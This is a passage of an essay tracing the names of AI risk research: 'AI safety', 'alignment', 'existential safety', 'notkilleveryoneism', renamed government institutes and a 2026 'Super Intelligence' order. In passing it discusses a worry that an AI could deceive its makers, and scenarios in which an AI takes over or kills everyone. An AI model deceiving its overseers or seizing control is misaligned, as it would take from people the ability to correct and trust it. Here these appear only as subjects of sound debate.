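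The two explanations are compatible. The authors most likely believed that small and large accidents had common causes, and chose small ones as examples because their colleagues would take those seriously. Krueger is right that the paper made the older worry more respectable, but he may be wrong to suggest that people adopted the term for that reason.

This does not settle whether small and large accidents are one problem. Experiments on robots are the right place to start if a superintelligent machine would fail in the same ways as a cleaning robot, only with worse results. But if its most dangerous failures would appear only once it could deceive its makers, as Bostrom feared, years of success with simpler systems could give false reassurance. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that the problems it described would become more important as AI improved, but its experiments could not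 rule out worse ones emerging too.

### Did researchers take the subject more seriously?

Amodei said the response was "extremely positive", more so than he had expected. Journalists treated the paper as the work of serious engineers and mostly left out killer robots. The best evidence that the paper reached sceptics comes from Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly rejected long-term fears about AI. Amodei recalled that a news article quoted Etzioni as saying, "These are the right people asking the right questions."

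Etzioni praised the authors as well as their questions. The speaker in *Building Anthropic* had hoped for this effect when he looked for credible colleagues. Amodei thought that sceptics like Etzioni had mostly objected to the vagueness of long-term risk, since nobody could tell them how to work on it. If so, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" impressed them because of its authors and the experiments it proposed, and the words "AI safety" may have contributed very little.

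People who already worried about advanced AI also welcomed the paper. In a newsletter, MIRI called it "a very promising new AI safety research agenda" and did not complain about being described as futurists. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, a Future of Life Institute post, called the paper a milestone and said its problems mattered for both near-term and long-term safety. Her approval is weaker evidence than Etzioni's because she had commented on the paper before publication.

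Attitudes had changed only partly. In the same interview, Conn described watching that summer's White House symposia on AI, where researchers repeatedly insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Amodei had never met anyone who told him that researchers should ignore safety altogether. Seth Baum, who studied global catastrophic risks, suspected that indifference was the greater obstacle. When he was an engineer and raised the social effects of research, his colleagues listened politely, then told him to get back to work.

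Other events were also drawing attention to the subject. The open letter had come out the year before, and Bostrom's book the year before that. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* noted that Google's DeepMind had announced work with Oxford researchers on a "kill switch" for AI barely two weeks before the paper. According to MIRI's newsletter, the White House was asking the public about "safety and control issues for AI", and Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, had publicly supported safety research.

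Funding was also becoming available. Open Philanthropy argued that the field was neglected and that researchers could already work on relevant technical problems, and Karnofsky said *Concrete Problems* showed the kind of research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. MIRI was turning towards machine learning too. Its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, based on a 2016 talk, asked how to make future systems act as intended if they resembled present ones. MIRI called this agenda "Alignment for Advanced ML Systems", so it was addressing much the same technology under a different name.

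"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave three reasons to expect more accidents: reinforcement learning was becoming more promising, agents and their environments were becoming more complex, and systems were acting with less human supervision. A researcher who noticed these trends might have become interested in accidents without reading the paper.

In August 2016, Amodei said that too few people had been working on such problems "at least a year ago", and that more were now joining. He mentioned people who had approached him since he moved to OpenAI, but did not say that the paper had persuaded them, so it is hard to give it most of the credit for this growth. Citation counts would not show how much it deserves, because researchers often cite a well-known agenda for work they would have done anyway.

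The paper's clearest contribution was giving interested researchers something to do. OpenAI acknowledged that many of them had wondered "just how much safety research can be done today", and the paper offered a list of experiments. An Anthropic co-founder remembered asking in 2016 how he could help with AI safety, although he was "not great at math". Some people told him he would need to be very good at decision theory, but people at OpenAI told him he could help by doing engineering, and he joined.

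## Why did some people replace "AI safety" with "AI notkilleveryoneism"?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave its subject a broad meaning, which helped to recruit researchers but made it harder to tell which of them were worried about extinction. Someone who works on "AI safety" may be trying to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone, a self-driving car from hitting a cyclist, or a chatbot from insulting its users. People could avoid this ambiguity by saying "alignment" until engineers began using that word for getting chatbots to follow instructions and refuse improper requests.

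By October 2022, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, was unhappy with the word "safety" and losing confidence in "alignment". In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, he wrote that people often described him as an "AI safety" researcher, and that many took the phrase to mean that humanity wins if somebody builds an AGI that is safe but useless. In the discussion that followed, someone added that people now used "AI alignment" for making very weak AIs do what we want. People who wanted a term that referred only to extinction tried both a serious one and a joke, "AI notkilleveryoneism".

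### "AI existential safety"

Andrew Critch, of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and David Krueger, then at Mila in Montreal, used the sober term "existential safety" in the title of their 2020 paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They thought one reason was that most research relevant to extinction also bears on smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it with smaller, more concrete examples, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on this point. They also thought some academics were put off because the idea of existential risk from AI had first become popular as science fiction.

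Critch and Krueger wrote mainly for AI researchers who already had some interest in the subject, and they said they were not trying to show that extinction was likely. They could name the outcome they feared, whereas Amodei and his colleagues had needed examples that sceptics would accept. Critch and Krueger focused on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because it is fairly concrete and almost everybody agrees it would be bad.

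Critch and Krueger thought the AI of 2020 was too limited to cause human extinction. Work on self-driving cars could still help later if its methods carried over to more powerful systems, but methods that worked only on weak systems could give people false confidence. They said people did not often consider fairness and accountability to be safety problems, but they included both in existential safety because badly governed AI could endanger everyone once it had enough influence over the world. Existential safety, as they used the term, therefore covered the most extreme part of AI safety and also drew on AI ethics.

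Critch (2020) defended the term "existential safety" that November in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He defined it as preventing AI from posing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance", which he noted was slightly more general than the definition in June. He expected the term to last because it answers the obvious question of what it has to do with existence. "AI safety", in ordinary English, has to include self-driving cars. He could see why people building a coalition might like such a broad phrase, but he didn't think they should tell themselves or anyone else that it always meant existential safety. He made a similar case for more precise terms in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. One listener summarised the problem in their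 notes as a "bait-and-switch" on both sides, since people who care about present systems and people who care about extinction can each come for one subject and find the other.

The new name also changed which research looked important. Critch gave ten areas of AI research what he called "entirely subjective" scores for their helpfulness to existential safety. Robustness to unfamiliar conditions, one of the five problems in the 2016 paper, got 1 out of 10, while fairness got 6 and accountability 8. He reasoned that companies need reliable products and will pay for robustness anyway, so more research on it mostly lets them release sooner. He thought accountability research, by contrast, can show that AI companies are technically able to meet a public demand, which makes it harder for them to refuse. Christiano disagreed about robustness, replying that if a company weighs reliability against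 speed, better methods will make its releases more reliable as well as earlier.

Other institutions took up the term "AI existential safety". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and includes work arguing that existing lists of technical problems are misguided. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone wrote a history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, and defined the term almost exactly as Critch had.

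"AI existential safety" worked less well in conversation. A LessWrong commenter complained that people easily take it to mean just "AI safety", which also covers self-driving cars. Another pointed out that "existential" is misleading too, since an existential risk need not end anybody's existence. Humanity could survive but permanently lose most of its prospects.

### Where the joke came from

The first use of "AI notkilleveryoneism" is hard to date. A post on MIRI's blog from 21 March 2023 opens by introducing a neglected "class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The only explanation of the word is "alignment" in brackets, so readers had probably met it before. Christiano called it a "recent amusing proposal" in a comment that probably dates from about the same time, because he also said there that he had switched to "alignment" in 2017 and had used it consistently for six years.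 Neither text identifies who coined "notkilleveryoneism".

Yudkowsky seems to have done the most to promote "AI notkilleveryoneism". A critic on LessWrong wrote that he had "led a campaign" to replace "AI safety" and "AI alignment" with it. The critic gave no date or example and was plainly annoyed, but Christiano also mentioned the proposal together with Yudkowsky's complaints about linguistic drift. According to another commenter, Yudkowsky said that "AI safety" now meant "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". Someone replied that those topics were usually called "AI ethics".

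The word spread in the spring of 2023, when it was becoming easier to talk about extinction in public. Worley credited that change to the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and to Yudkowsky's response to it. Worley's post is titled "AI Notkilleveryoneism" but does not use the word again. The account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes made many of the jokes in a large collection that Victor Li and others compiled. AI Safety Info, a website with the older term in its name, adopted the collection because memes are easy to remember and share.

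People used different forms of the word. Some wrote "notkilleverybodyism", and a LessWrong user wanted to rename the AI Alignment Forum "The Technical Research for AIdontkilleveryoneism Forum", or a pronounceable variation of that.

### Why the joke might work

Almost any harm is in some sense a failure of safety, so the meaning of "safety" is easy to broaden. The meaning of "notkilleveryoneism" is much harder to broaden. A bank that removes racial bias from its lending software has done something worthwhile, but it couldn't credibly claim progress on not killing everyone. The word is also too odd for others to borrow. Engineers adopted "alignment" for chatbots because it was available and sounded technical, but few of them would want "notkilleveryoneism" on a product page or in a doctoral thesis.

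Yudkowsky came close to giving this reason himself. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* in the news site Semafor, quotes him as wanting different names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for making banks' use of AI fair. He thought it was usually wiser to think about different problems separately. But he was arguing for separate names in general, and did not say that he had picked "AI notkilleveryoneism" because nobody would steal it, or which audience it was for. The choice was probably strategic, but this is unproven.

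One LessWrong reader doubted that any choice of words could prevent dilution. He argued that anyone who wants a mainstream term for catastrophic risk has to make the idea itself mainstream, and should expect people to water it down as it spreads. Even "catastrophic risk" could come to mean accidents that kill dozens of people. If he is right, the joke term "AI notkilleveryoneism" has kept its meaning mainly because so few people use it.

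### Does it have to be everyone?

Christiano liked the joke in "AI notkilleveryoneism", but he applied the term only to the risk that an AI deliberately kills everyone, which he considered a small part of existential safety.

| Outcome | AI safety, broad sense | AI existential safety (Critch) | AI notkilleveryoneism (Christiano) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's AI lends unfairly | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
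| Terrorists use an AI to kill everyone | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| An AI takes over permanently but leaves many people alive | Covered | Covered, if this is as bad as extinction | Not covered |
| An AI deliberately kills everyone | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A LessWrong critic objected that the third outcome in the table is more likely than the fourth. He thought that if AIs took over, the chance that literally everybody would die was below 50%, though the chance of at least a billion deaths was substantial. He argued that a misaligned AI might be very slightly kind, as humans would probably not exterminate every alien they met, or that it might gain from a bargain that kept people alive. He compared "notkilleveryoneism" to "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism", which would be a misleading name for the reasonable effort to stop Vladimir Putin from gaining more power, because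 even a much more powerful Putin would probably not kill every American. He also suspected Soares and Yudkowsky of talking as if everyone would die while admitting, when pressed, that some people might survive.

The person he was addressing replied that the name of a problem is not a forecast, since people can work on preventing AI from killing everyone without believing there is a 90% chance that it will. This answers the charge of exaggeration but not the comparison with Putin, which was a complaint that the word names the wrong outcome.

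*But why would the AI kill us?* defends the stronger claim that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. The argument does not help much here because, in the discussion below it, the writer declined to go deeply into whether an AI might care about people a little, a possibility on which the critic's case largely rests. A reader, apparently Christiano, thought a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, and put the chance closer to 50% than 99%.

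Worley had the opposite worry, that even "notkilleveryoneism" understated what people could lose. He wrote that it still felt weird to say that the stakes were "higher than merely killing all humans".

### Formal settings

Ord had found "Friendly AI" unusable in conversations with the British government, and "notkilleveryoneism" would probably have been no easier to use. The word has stayed mostly in blogs, comments and memes. The Future of Life Institute instead used "AI existential safety" for its formal definition, and Burden and his co-authors used it in the title of an academic chapter.

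Supporters of the joke could reply that one subject can have two names, a sober one for grant applications and a blunt one for arguments. Christiano used both this way in a single comment. But people can also be blunt without the joke. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in words suitable for the general public. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who disagree with the book, considered it the closest thing yet to a canonical case for AI doom.

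### "Doomers"

The critic who accused Yudkowsky of leading a campaign thought the campaign had left Yudkowsky's movement without a name its members endorsed. People told the critic that "AI safety" now belonged to a different group with a different political programme, and that "doomers" was rude. He chose to be rude rather than inaccurate, but said he would happily switch if the members agreed on something better. He thought "AI pessimist" was not a terrible candidate, but he expected outsiders to take it over as they had taken over "AI safety".

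He had a point that finding a name was the movement's job. A movement that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on political advocacy, as he put it, can't expect everyone to wait until it has chosen one. But he exaggerated how much it lacked one. In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues, who were unfriendly to it, still wrote of "the AI safety community", and in April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer referred to "the AI safety movement".

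The same article shows how opponents were using the word "doomer" by then. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, industry insiders including Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Both men could have used a politer term, and Sacks in particular would probably have found a hostile name for the movement whatever it called itself. Some of the movement's members had also started calling themselves doomers, including one who wrote on LessWrong that "we doomers" would rather not be murdered by AIs.

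### Who changed the meaning of "safety"?

"AI notkilleveryoneism" was a response to the loss of the term "AI safety", and people disagree about who caused that loss. The question matters because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*, the boundaries of a field affect which researchers count as experts, what they read, whom they work with and whom politicians listen to.

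Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people in the field of AI bias had been "very scornful" of extinction risk. He guessed that they were trying to broaden every word for efforts against extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". Mike Solana, a venture capitalist and frequent critic of content moderation, also thought the confusion was deliberate, but he thought it helped people who wanted to promote diversity and were good at working within bureaucracies.

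Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave almost the opposite account. She said that academic researchers and the "trust and safety" teams at technology companies were the first to work on safe algorithms, and that their work "always included a broad definition of safety". In her view, Britain's new AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow the subject to technical problems with future systems, while the American government was keeping the older, broader meaning.

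Dated texts do not support "always", at least for the phrase "AI safety". The 2016 paper listed privacy and fairness separately from the accidents that it called safety problems. Four years later, Critch and Krueger still said that people did not often consider fairness a safety problem. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun working on AI safety at OpenAI, said in a talk that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. Häggström (2024) writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that Aaronson had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Aaronson's mistake slightly supports Nelson, because it shows that an intelligent outsider could understand the phrase as she did, though people inside the two fields did not.

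Harding and Kirk-Giannini provide the best evidence against her, because they agree with her about what "AI safety" ought to mean. They want it to cover every effort to prevent harm from AI, including work on bias and surveillance, so they had no reason to invent the narrower usage they describe and regret. They say that researchers often define AI safety broadly, but that in practice many treat bias and privacy as marginal and concentrate on catastrophes from future systems.

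Nelson's claim is easier to defend if she meant the subject rather than the phrase, because people had worked on harmful algorithms for years without calling it AI safety. Albergotti similarly writes that for most of the previous decade, a small group worried about catastrophe used "AI safety" among themselves, and that until recently people who studied bias or surveillance thought they were in separate fields.

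Yudkowsky was right that the meaning of "AI safety" had moved. In *What is 'AI alignment'?* (July 2023), Snoswell listed "bias, misuse and labour exploitation" as concrete AI safety issues and complained that many in Silicon Valley saw safety through the "speculative lens" of alignment. Yudkowsky's theory would predict that a critic of speculation about the future would use the term for present harms. But Snoswell's article shows no plan to destroy the term. He may have been using "safety" in its ordinary sense, at a time when the British government was preparing a summit on AI safety. Nelson argued in *Science* the same month that making advanced AI safe "means understanding and mitigating risks" to human rights and democracy as well. It would be unusual for someone trying to sabotage a term to explain in a leading journal why it should be broader.

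His theory also leaves out the role of people on his own side. If Krueger is right about why "AI safety" caught on around 2015, the first people to broaden the term were worried about extinction and wanted to gain respectability by association. Yudkowsky, at least, could say he had not chosen the name, since he had warned in 2014 that "safe AI" was a bad one.

Not everyone who cared about extinction would have welcomed a sharp line between the two subjects. Yudkowsky gave fair lending as an example of a separate problem, but Critch had rated fairness research 6 out of 10 for how much it helps with existential safety. They could both be right, since work on one problem can help with a different one.

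Anthony Aguirre, who ran the Future of Life Institute, preferred to drop the umbrella term and name each concern. If people were worried about deepfakes, he said, they should talk about deepfakes. Albergotti agreed, and compared the broad use of "AI safety" to asking America's workplace-safety agency to also prevent discrimination, retrain redundant workers and cut carbon emissions. Someone who had attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee warned Albergotti that conservatives would come to hear "AI safety" as "woke AI". Krueger thinks this has since happened. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* he writes that the Trump administration and technology companies used the association with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about both unemployment and extinction.

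### Did "alignment" ever mean "doesn't kill everyone"?

Christiano agreed that people needed a word for preventing extinction, but he disagreed that anyone had taken "alignment" from them. He cited early definitions from Russell, MIRI, Bostrom and Yudkowsky to show that each was broader than not killing everyone. Even Bostrom's control problem covered any harm to the interests of the project that built the machine. An AI that spared everyone but made their lives miserable would fail by all of these definitions, except possibly Bostrom's.

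The person Christiano was answering conceded that "alignment" had never referred exclusively to existential risk, but said that people on LessWrong had usually been talking about that risk, and that Bostrom's "harm" clearly did not include gender bias. He also thought that teaching GPT to understand and follow instructions better improved its capabilities. Christiano split that example into two cases. If the model does not understand an instruction, teaching it to understand is capability work. If it understands but does something else, training it to comply is alignment, even if the model is harmless.

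The texts from 2014 and early 2015 support Christiano's view of the goals and his opponent's view of the machines involved. MIRI's definition requires much more than survival, but it applies only to a "smarter-than-human system", and Bostrom defined his problem for a superintelligence. No early definition said "doesn't kill everyone", but the machines MIRI and Bostrom had in mind were capable of killing everyone. Christiano noticed the restriction to such machines and did not think it helped. He argued that if the control problem exists only for superintelligence, then either nobody can work on it today or people have to argue about which present-day research will matter later, and they can't settle that argument with a definition.

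He was right that there was no pure meaning for the companies to corrupt, but a word can be a useful signal without a tidy definition. Krueger quotes his own 2021 doctoral thesis, which said that "AI Alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and was "more specific to x-safety", his abbreviation for existential safety. This shows that as late as 2021 a researcher could say "alignment" and expect colleagues to think of extinction. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes how chatbots then made alignment an everyday engineering problem, and people who had used the word to signal extinction risk had to look for another.

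## Which names were chosen for governments?

People who worry about AI also have to talk to officials, who may know little about the subject and have sceptical colleagues. Ord complained in 2014 that he could not say "Friendly AI" to the British government without undermining his own points. In *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* (1 October 2017), Sharkey proposed a term meant partly for such conversations. By 2025, governments were choosing the names themselves.

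### "AI accidents"

Sharkey wanted people to say "AI accidents" more often and "AI risk" less often. He defined an accident as unintended harm from a badly designed system, a definition he took from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He objected that people used "AI risk", a general phrase, for one particular danger, a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. As a result, sceptics who did worry about smaller failures ended up arguing against "AI risk" as a whole, and newcomers thought of science fiction.

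The word "accidents" would put everyone's concerns on a single scale. Sharkey's examples included a self-driving car that crashes because of a software fault, and a household robot that cooks the cat when told to cook something for dinner. At the far end was the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary superintelligence that destroys the world to make paperclips. People could disagree about how severe an accident to worry about and still agree to fund research on preventing accidents. Newcomers could also tell from the word that the machine need not be malicious.

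Sharkey thought this would help most in hierarchical organisations such as governments, where officials may be ridiculed for bringing up human extinction. If a department is already discussing accidents of every size, the largest are on the agenda unless somebody argues for removing them. He compared the choice of name to the choice between "gun control" and "gun violence prevention", which direct attention to different sides of the same policy.

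He had no evidence that officials would react as he hoped. One reader suggested testing the phrase "AI accidents" in the next survey of AI researchers. Another replied that the answers would be hard to interpret, because researchers might approve of preventing accidents while thinking only of self-driving cars. A public-policy student who got funny looks when he mentioned "AI risks" offered to try "AI accidents" on his classmates.

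The main objection was that the phrase would win agreement by hiding what people disagreed about. One critic predicted that its users would promote the specific fears of Bostrom and MIRI, but when challenged would defend the modest idea of preventing accidents. He also thought "accident" misdescribed those fears. An accident is a departure from a system's normal behaviour, whereas Bostrom feared a machine that would cause disaster by competently doing what it normally does. Sharkey had acknowledged that not every catastrophe would be an accident, but the critic's objection applies to the central case.

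Another reader worried that computer scientists would relabel their work as AI safety once governments began to fund it, as chemists had relabelled theirs "nanotechnology" when that attracted grants. He pointed out that most robotics could count as accident prevention because robots often crash into things. Sharkey thought the danger of such confusion was small. Someone else asked whether "accidents" might acquire the bad reputation that "risk" already had.

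### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, Kyle chose the word "security", which has almost the opposite connotation to "accidents". Security usually means protection from somebody, and most of the dangers he listed, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, involve a person who intends harm.

Kyle explained the new name in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying it brought the institute "into line with what most people would expect" it to be doing. His later letter to Parliament also mentioned "public expectations". So he had the public in mind as well as the security officials at the conference, though he cited no poll showing what the public expected. In the speech he also addressed companies, arguing that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it and promising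 that the institute's tests were "not a barrier to market access".

The risk of losing control of AI stayed in the remit. Kyle told the conference that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but he also said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He said that losing control of advanced AI, and of AGI in particular, "would be catastrophic" and had to be avoided "at all costs", a position most doomsayers would accept.

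It is harder to establish what the institute gave up, because the government denied that it had given up anything. In the written statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described the team's priorities as ones "they have always focussed on" and said that his department dealt with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, likewise said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's focus had been on security "from the start".

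A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, however, said the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias, after promising to deal with a wider range of harms through the institute. Nelson, who wanted a broad remit, had already complained in 2024 of the institute's narrow focus. So Kyle was probably right about what the staff mostly did before the announcement made that focus official, and the critic may also have been right about what ministers had promised.

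The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office to study how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. Kyle instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country and to share the results with allies.

The new name has had little effect on how the institute describes itself. Its abbreviation is still AISI. The UK government's *AI Security Institute*, a page that places the institute in the Cabinet Office, states a mission that would suit either name: to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

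### From "safety" to "innovation" in America

The American renaming that June changed more of the institute's task. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the old institute as an office for understanding and defining AI's risks and advising on how to reduce them. Lutnick wanted its successor, CAISI, to concentrate more on the potential of commercial AI, while still looking for vulnerabilities. The U.S. Department of Commerce's statement calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" and uses the word "safety" only in the old institute's name.

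Some of the centre's duties are promotional or diplomatic. It is to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, look for "backdoors" in adversaries' products, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The centre would thus evaluate American companies' models and also defend those companies abroad.

Its evaluations continue, but they are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of human control is not listed. The phrase "such as" means it could still be included, but "demonstrable" favours dangers that current models can already exhibit, and the people who worry most about superintelligence expect the worst failures to come later.

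| | United Kingdom, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason given | The name should match a focus on serious risks and what the public expects | Security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation |
| Ruled out | Bias and freedom of speech | Nothing by name |
| Kept | Research on weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of human control | Evaluations of AI systems; its place within NIST |
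| New or more prominent | Criminal misuse; testing models from any country | Serving industry; assessing rivals' AI; opposing foreign regulation |
| Staff numbers, before or after | Not in the announcements | Not in the announcement |

Observers disagreed about how significant the American change was. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, Chris MacKenzie welcomed it as "the continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and also noticed a contradiction in Lutnick's promises that security standards would no longer limit innovators and that CAISI would keep their systems up to "our national security standards". MacKenzie's description fits the evaluations, while Carvao's fits the list as a whole.

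The missing staff numbers make it harder to judge how much the institutes changed, since an institute can keep a duty in its remit but lose the people who carried it out. Kyle boasted of the largest government team in the world working on AI's capabilities and risks, but gave no figure. Judging by the remits alone, Britain mostly changed its institute's name and made an existing boundary explicit, while the United States changed both the name and part of the remit.

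### "Super intelligence"

In September 2026 President Trump renamed AI. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* traces the change to a social-media post of 21 September in which he wrote of "AI or, SI (SUPER INTELLIGENCE)" and argued against slowing its development. The next day he told the United Nations General Assembly that all American documents, "and hopefully the world's", would use the new term. According to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, "supreme" and "superior" had also appeared on his social media as possible names.

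He made it official on 29 September in an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites and reports. It does not require them to alter old regulations or contracts, and it cannot change the wording of laws.

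Trump and his staff objected to both the accuracy and the sound of "artificial intelligence". The order describes today's systems as far beyond what scientists imagined when they named the field seventy years ago. A White House fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, adds that the term implies merely imitating or automating human thought. Trump's own objection was to the word "artificial", which he told the United Nations makes the technology "sound fake". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes him as telling reporters that "the other word is a fake word", and in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* he proposes calling the press "artificial news".

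The stated reason was how the word sounds to listeners, so this was a strategic renaming, probably aimed at the public. Hindustan Times reported that Trump wanted to improve the public's view of AI amid anger about electricity prices and lost jobs, and Tom's Hardware wrote that he thought AI had only a branding problem. Both may be right, but neither quotes him or an official saying so.

It is also unclear whether the industry helped choose the term. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist quoted by The Week, thought developers had every interest in calling their products "super", but that does not show that they asked for the term. Trump told reporters that the world's greatest experts had made the change. Tom's Hardware took him to mean the executives who had just had lunch at the White House, but he had announced the term a week before that lunch.

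### What the new term refers to

For now, "Super Intelligence" refers to exactly what "artificial intelligence" did. The order adopts the definition of AI in an existing law, which covers machine-based systems, including spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The order's opening section justifies the name by citing the abilities of the most advanced systems, so its reasons apply to far fewer systems than its definition covers.

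Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sixty days to propose a legal definition that would fit those powers better. The deadline was 28 November, and no proposal seems to have become public by early December. Congress would have to pass any new definition for it to replace the one in the law.

The order's use of the term also conflicts with an older meaning. Researchers had long used "superintelligence", as Bostrom did in the title of his book, for a future machine that surpasses people at almost everything. Tom's Guide points out that a government report on the risks of "super intelligence" could now be about chatbots or about a machine more capable than any human. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, which sounds like a ban on AI in the executive branch's new vocabulary.

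The renaming therefore also took over a term that others were using. "Superintelligence" was one of the few words that people worried about extinction could still use without explaining which machines they meant. Nothing in the order or in Trump's remarks suggests that he wanted to take it away from them.

Several critics thought the name claimed too much. Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, told the BBC that it "exaggerates the current capacities of AI" and doubted it would stick. In October, Litt argued in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (2026) that even the old vocabulary emphasized "intelligence" too much and "artifice" too little.

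### The accord and later usage

On the day of the order, Trump and six technology executives also signed a voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* gives its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) use the industry's usual terms. They apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", the most advanced ones, and commit them to monitoring those models' "alignment" and improving "the safety of their systems". The administration had removed "safety" from an institute's name but still used the word for what the companies agreed to improve.

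Kratsios was using the new term before the order. MeriTalk reports that he used it at the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, the day after Trump's speech to the General Assembly.

Written usage was less consistent. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change on a website whose menu still included "Lead the World in AI". The order did not mention CAISI, which had "AI" in a name less than sixteen months old. When officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December to set deadlines, Reuters called the agreement an "AI accord" in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A Brazilian report of the meeting, TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), used "SI" but explained it as Trump's term for artificial intelligence. It also listed one company as "SpaceXSI", which Reuters called "SpaceX".

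## Where do published histories say the field began?

Anyone who writes a history of worries about AI has to name them, and the choice of name affects where the history starts. Published accounts differ by almost four centuries. Timelines Wiki begins its timeline of "AI safety" with the golem, in about 1630. Burden and colleagues, whose subject is "AI existential safety", begin with Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues date the community they study to the early 2000s in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post based on a table of 323 events, starts in 2005. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues trace AI safety and AI ethics to older disciplines, but say neither field took formal shape until the mid-2010s.

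Other writers name founders instead of a starting date. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that AI safety "originates with" philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) credits Bostrom alone with first describing alignment as an agenda separate from making AI more capable.

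| Account | Stated subject | Start | Founders | Sources and method | Was the label in use then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines Wiki | AI safety | About 1630 | None; organisations from 2000 | Dated list of events, stories and publications | No |
| Burden and colleagues | AI existential safety | 1950 | Turing and Good as forerunners; Yudkowsky and Bostrom for formal work | Narrative review of published ideas | No; it dates from about 2020 |
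| Ahmed and colleagues | The AI safety "epistemic community" | Early 2000s | A community, not individuals | Analysis of forums and career advice, forecasting, research and prizes | Doubtful; SIAI said "Friendly AI" |
| *A Genealogy of AI Safety* | AI safety | 2005 | Bostrom's institute, then MIRI | Table of events, with counts of preprints | Doubtful |
| Navaie | Alignment | 2011–2014 | Bostrom | Brief history in a paper on research standards | Not by Bostrom, who said "control problem" |
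| Roytburg and Miller | AI safety, as distinct from AI ethics | Not given | Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Brief history before a study of conference papers | Not for either man's early work |
| Bo and colleagues | "AI Safety & Ethics" (AISE) | Mid-2010s, with older roots | Older disciplines; Bostrom and Yudkowsky for alignment | Brief history before a survey and interviews | "AI safety", yes; "AISE" is their own |

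Only Bo and colleagues start at a time when people were certainly calling the field "AI safety".
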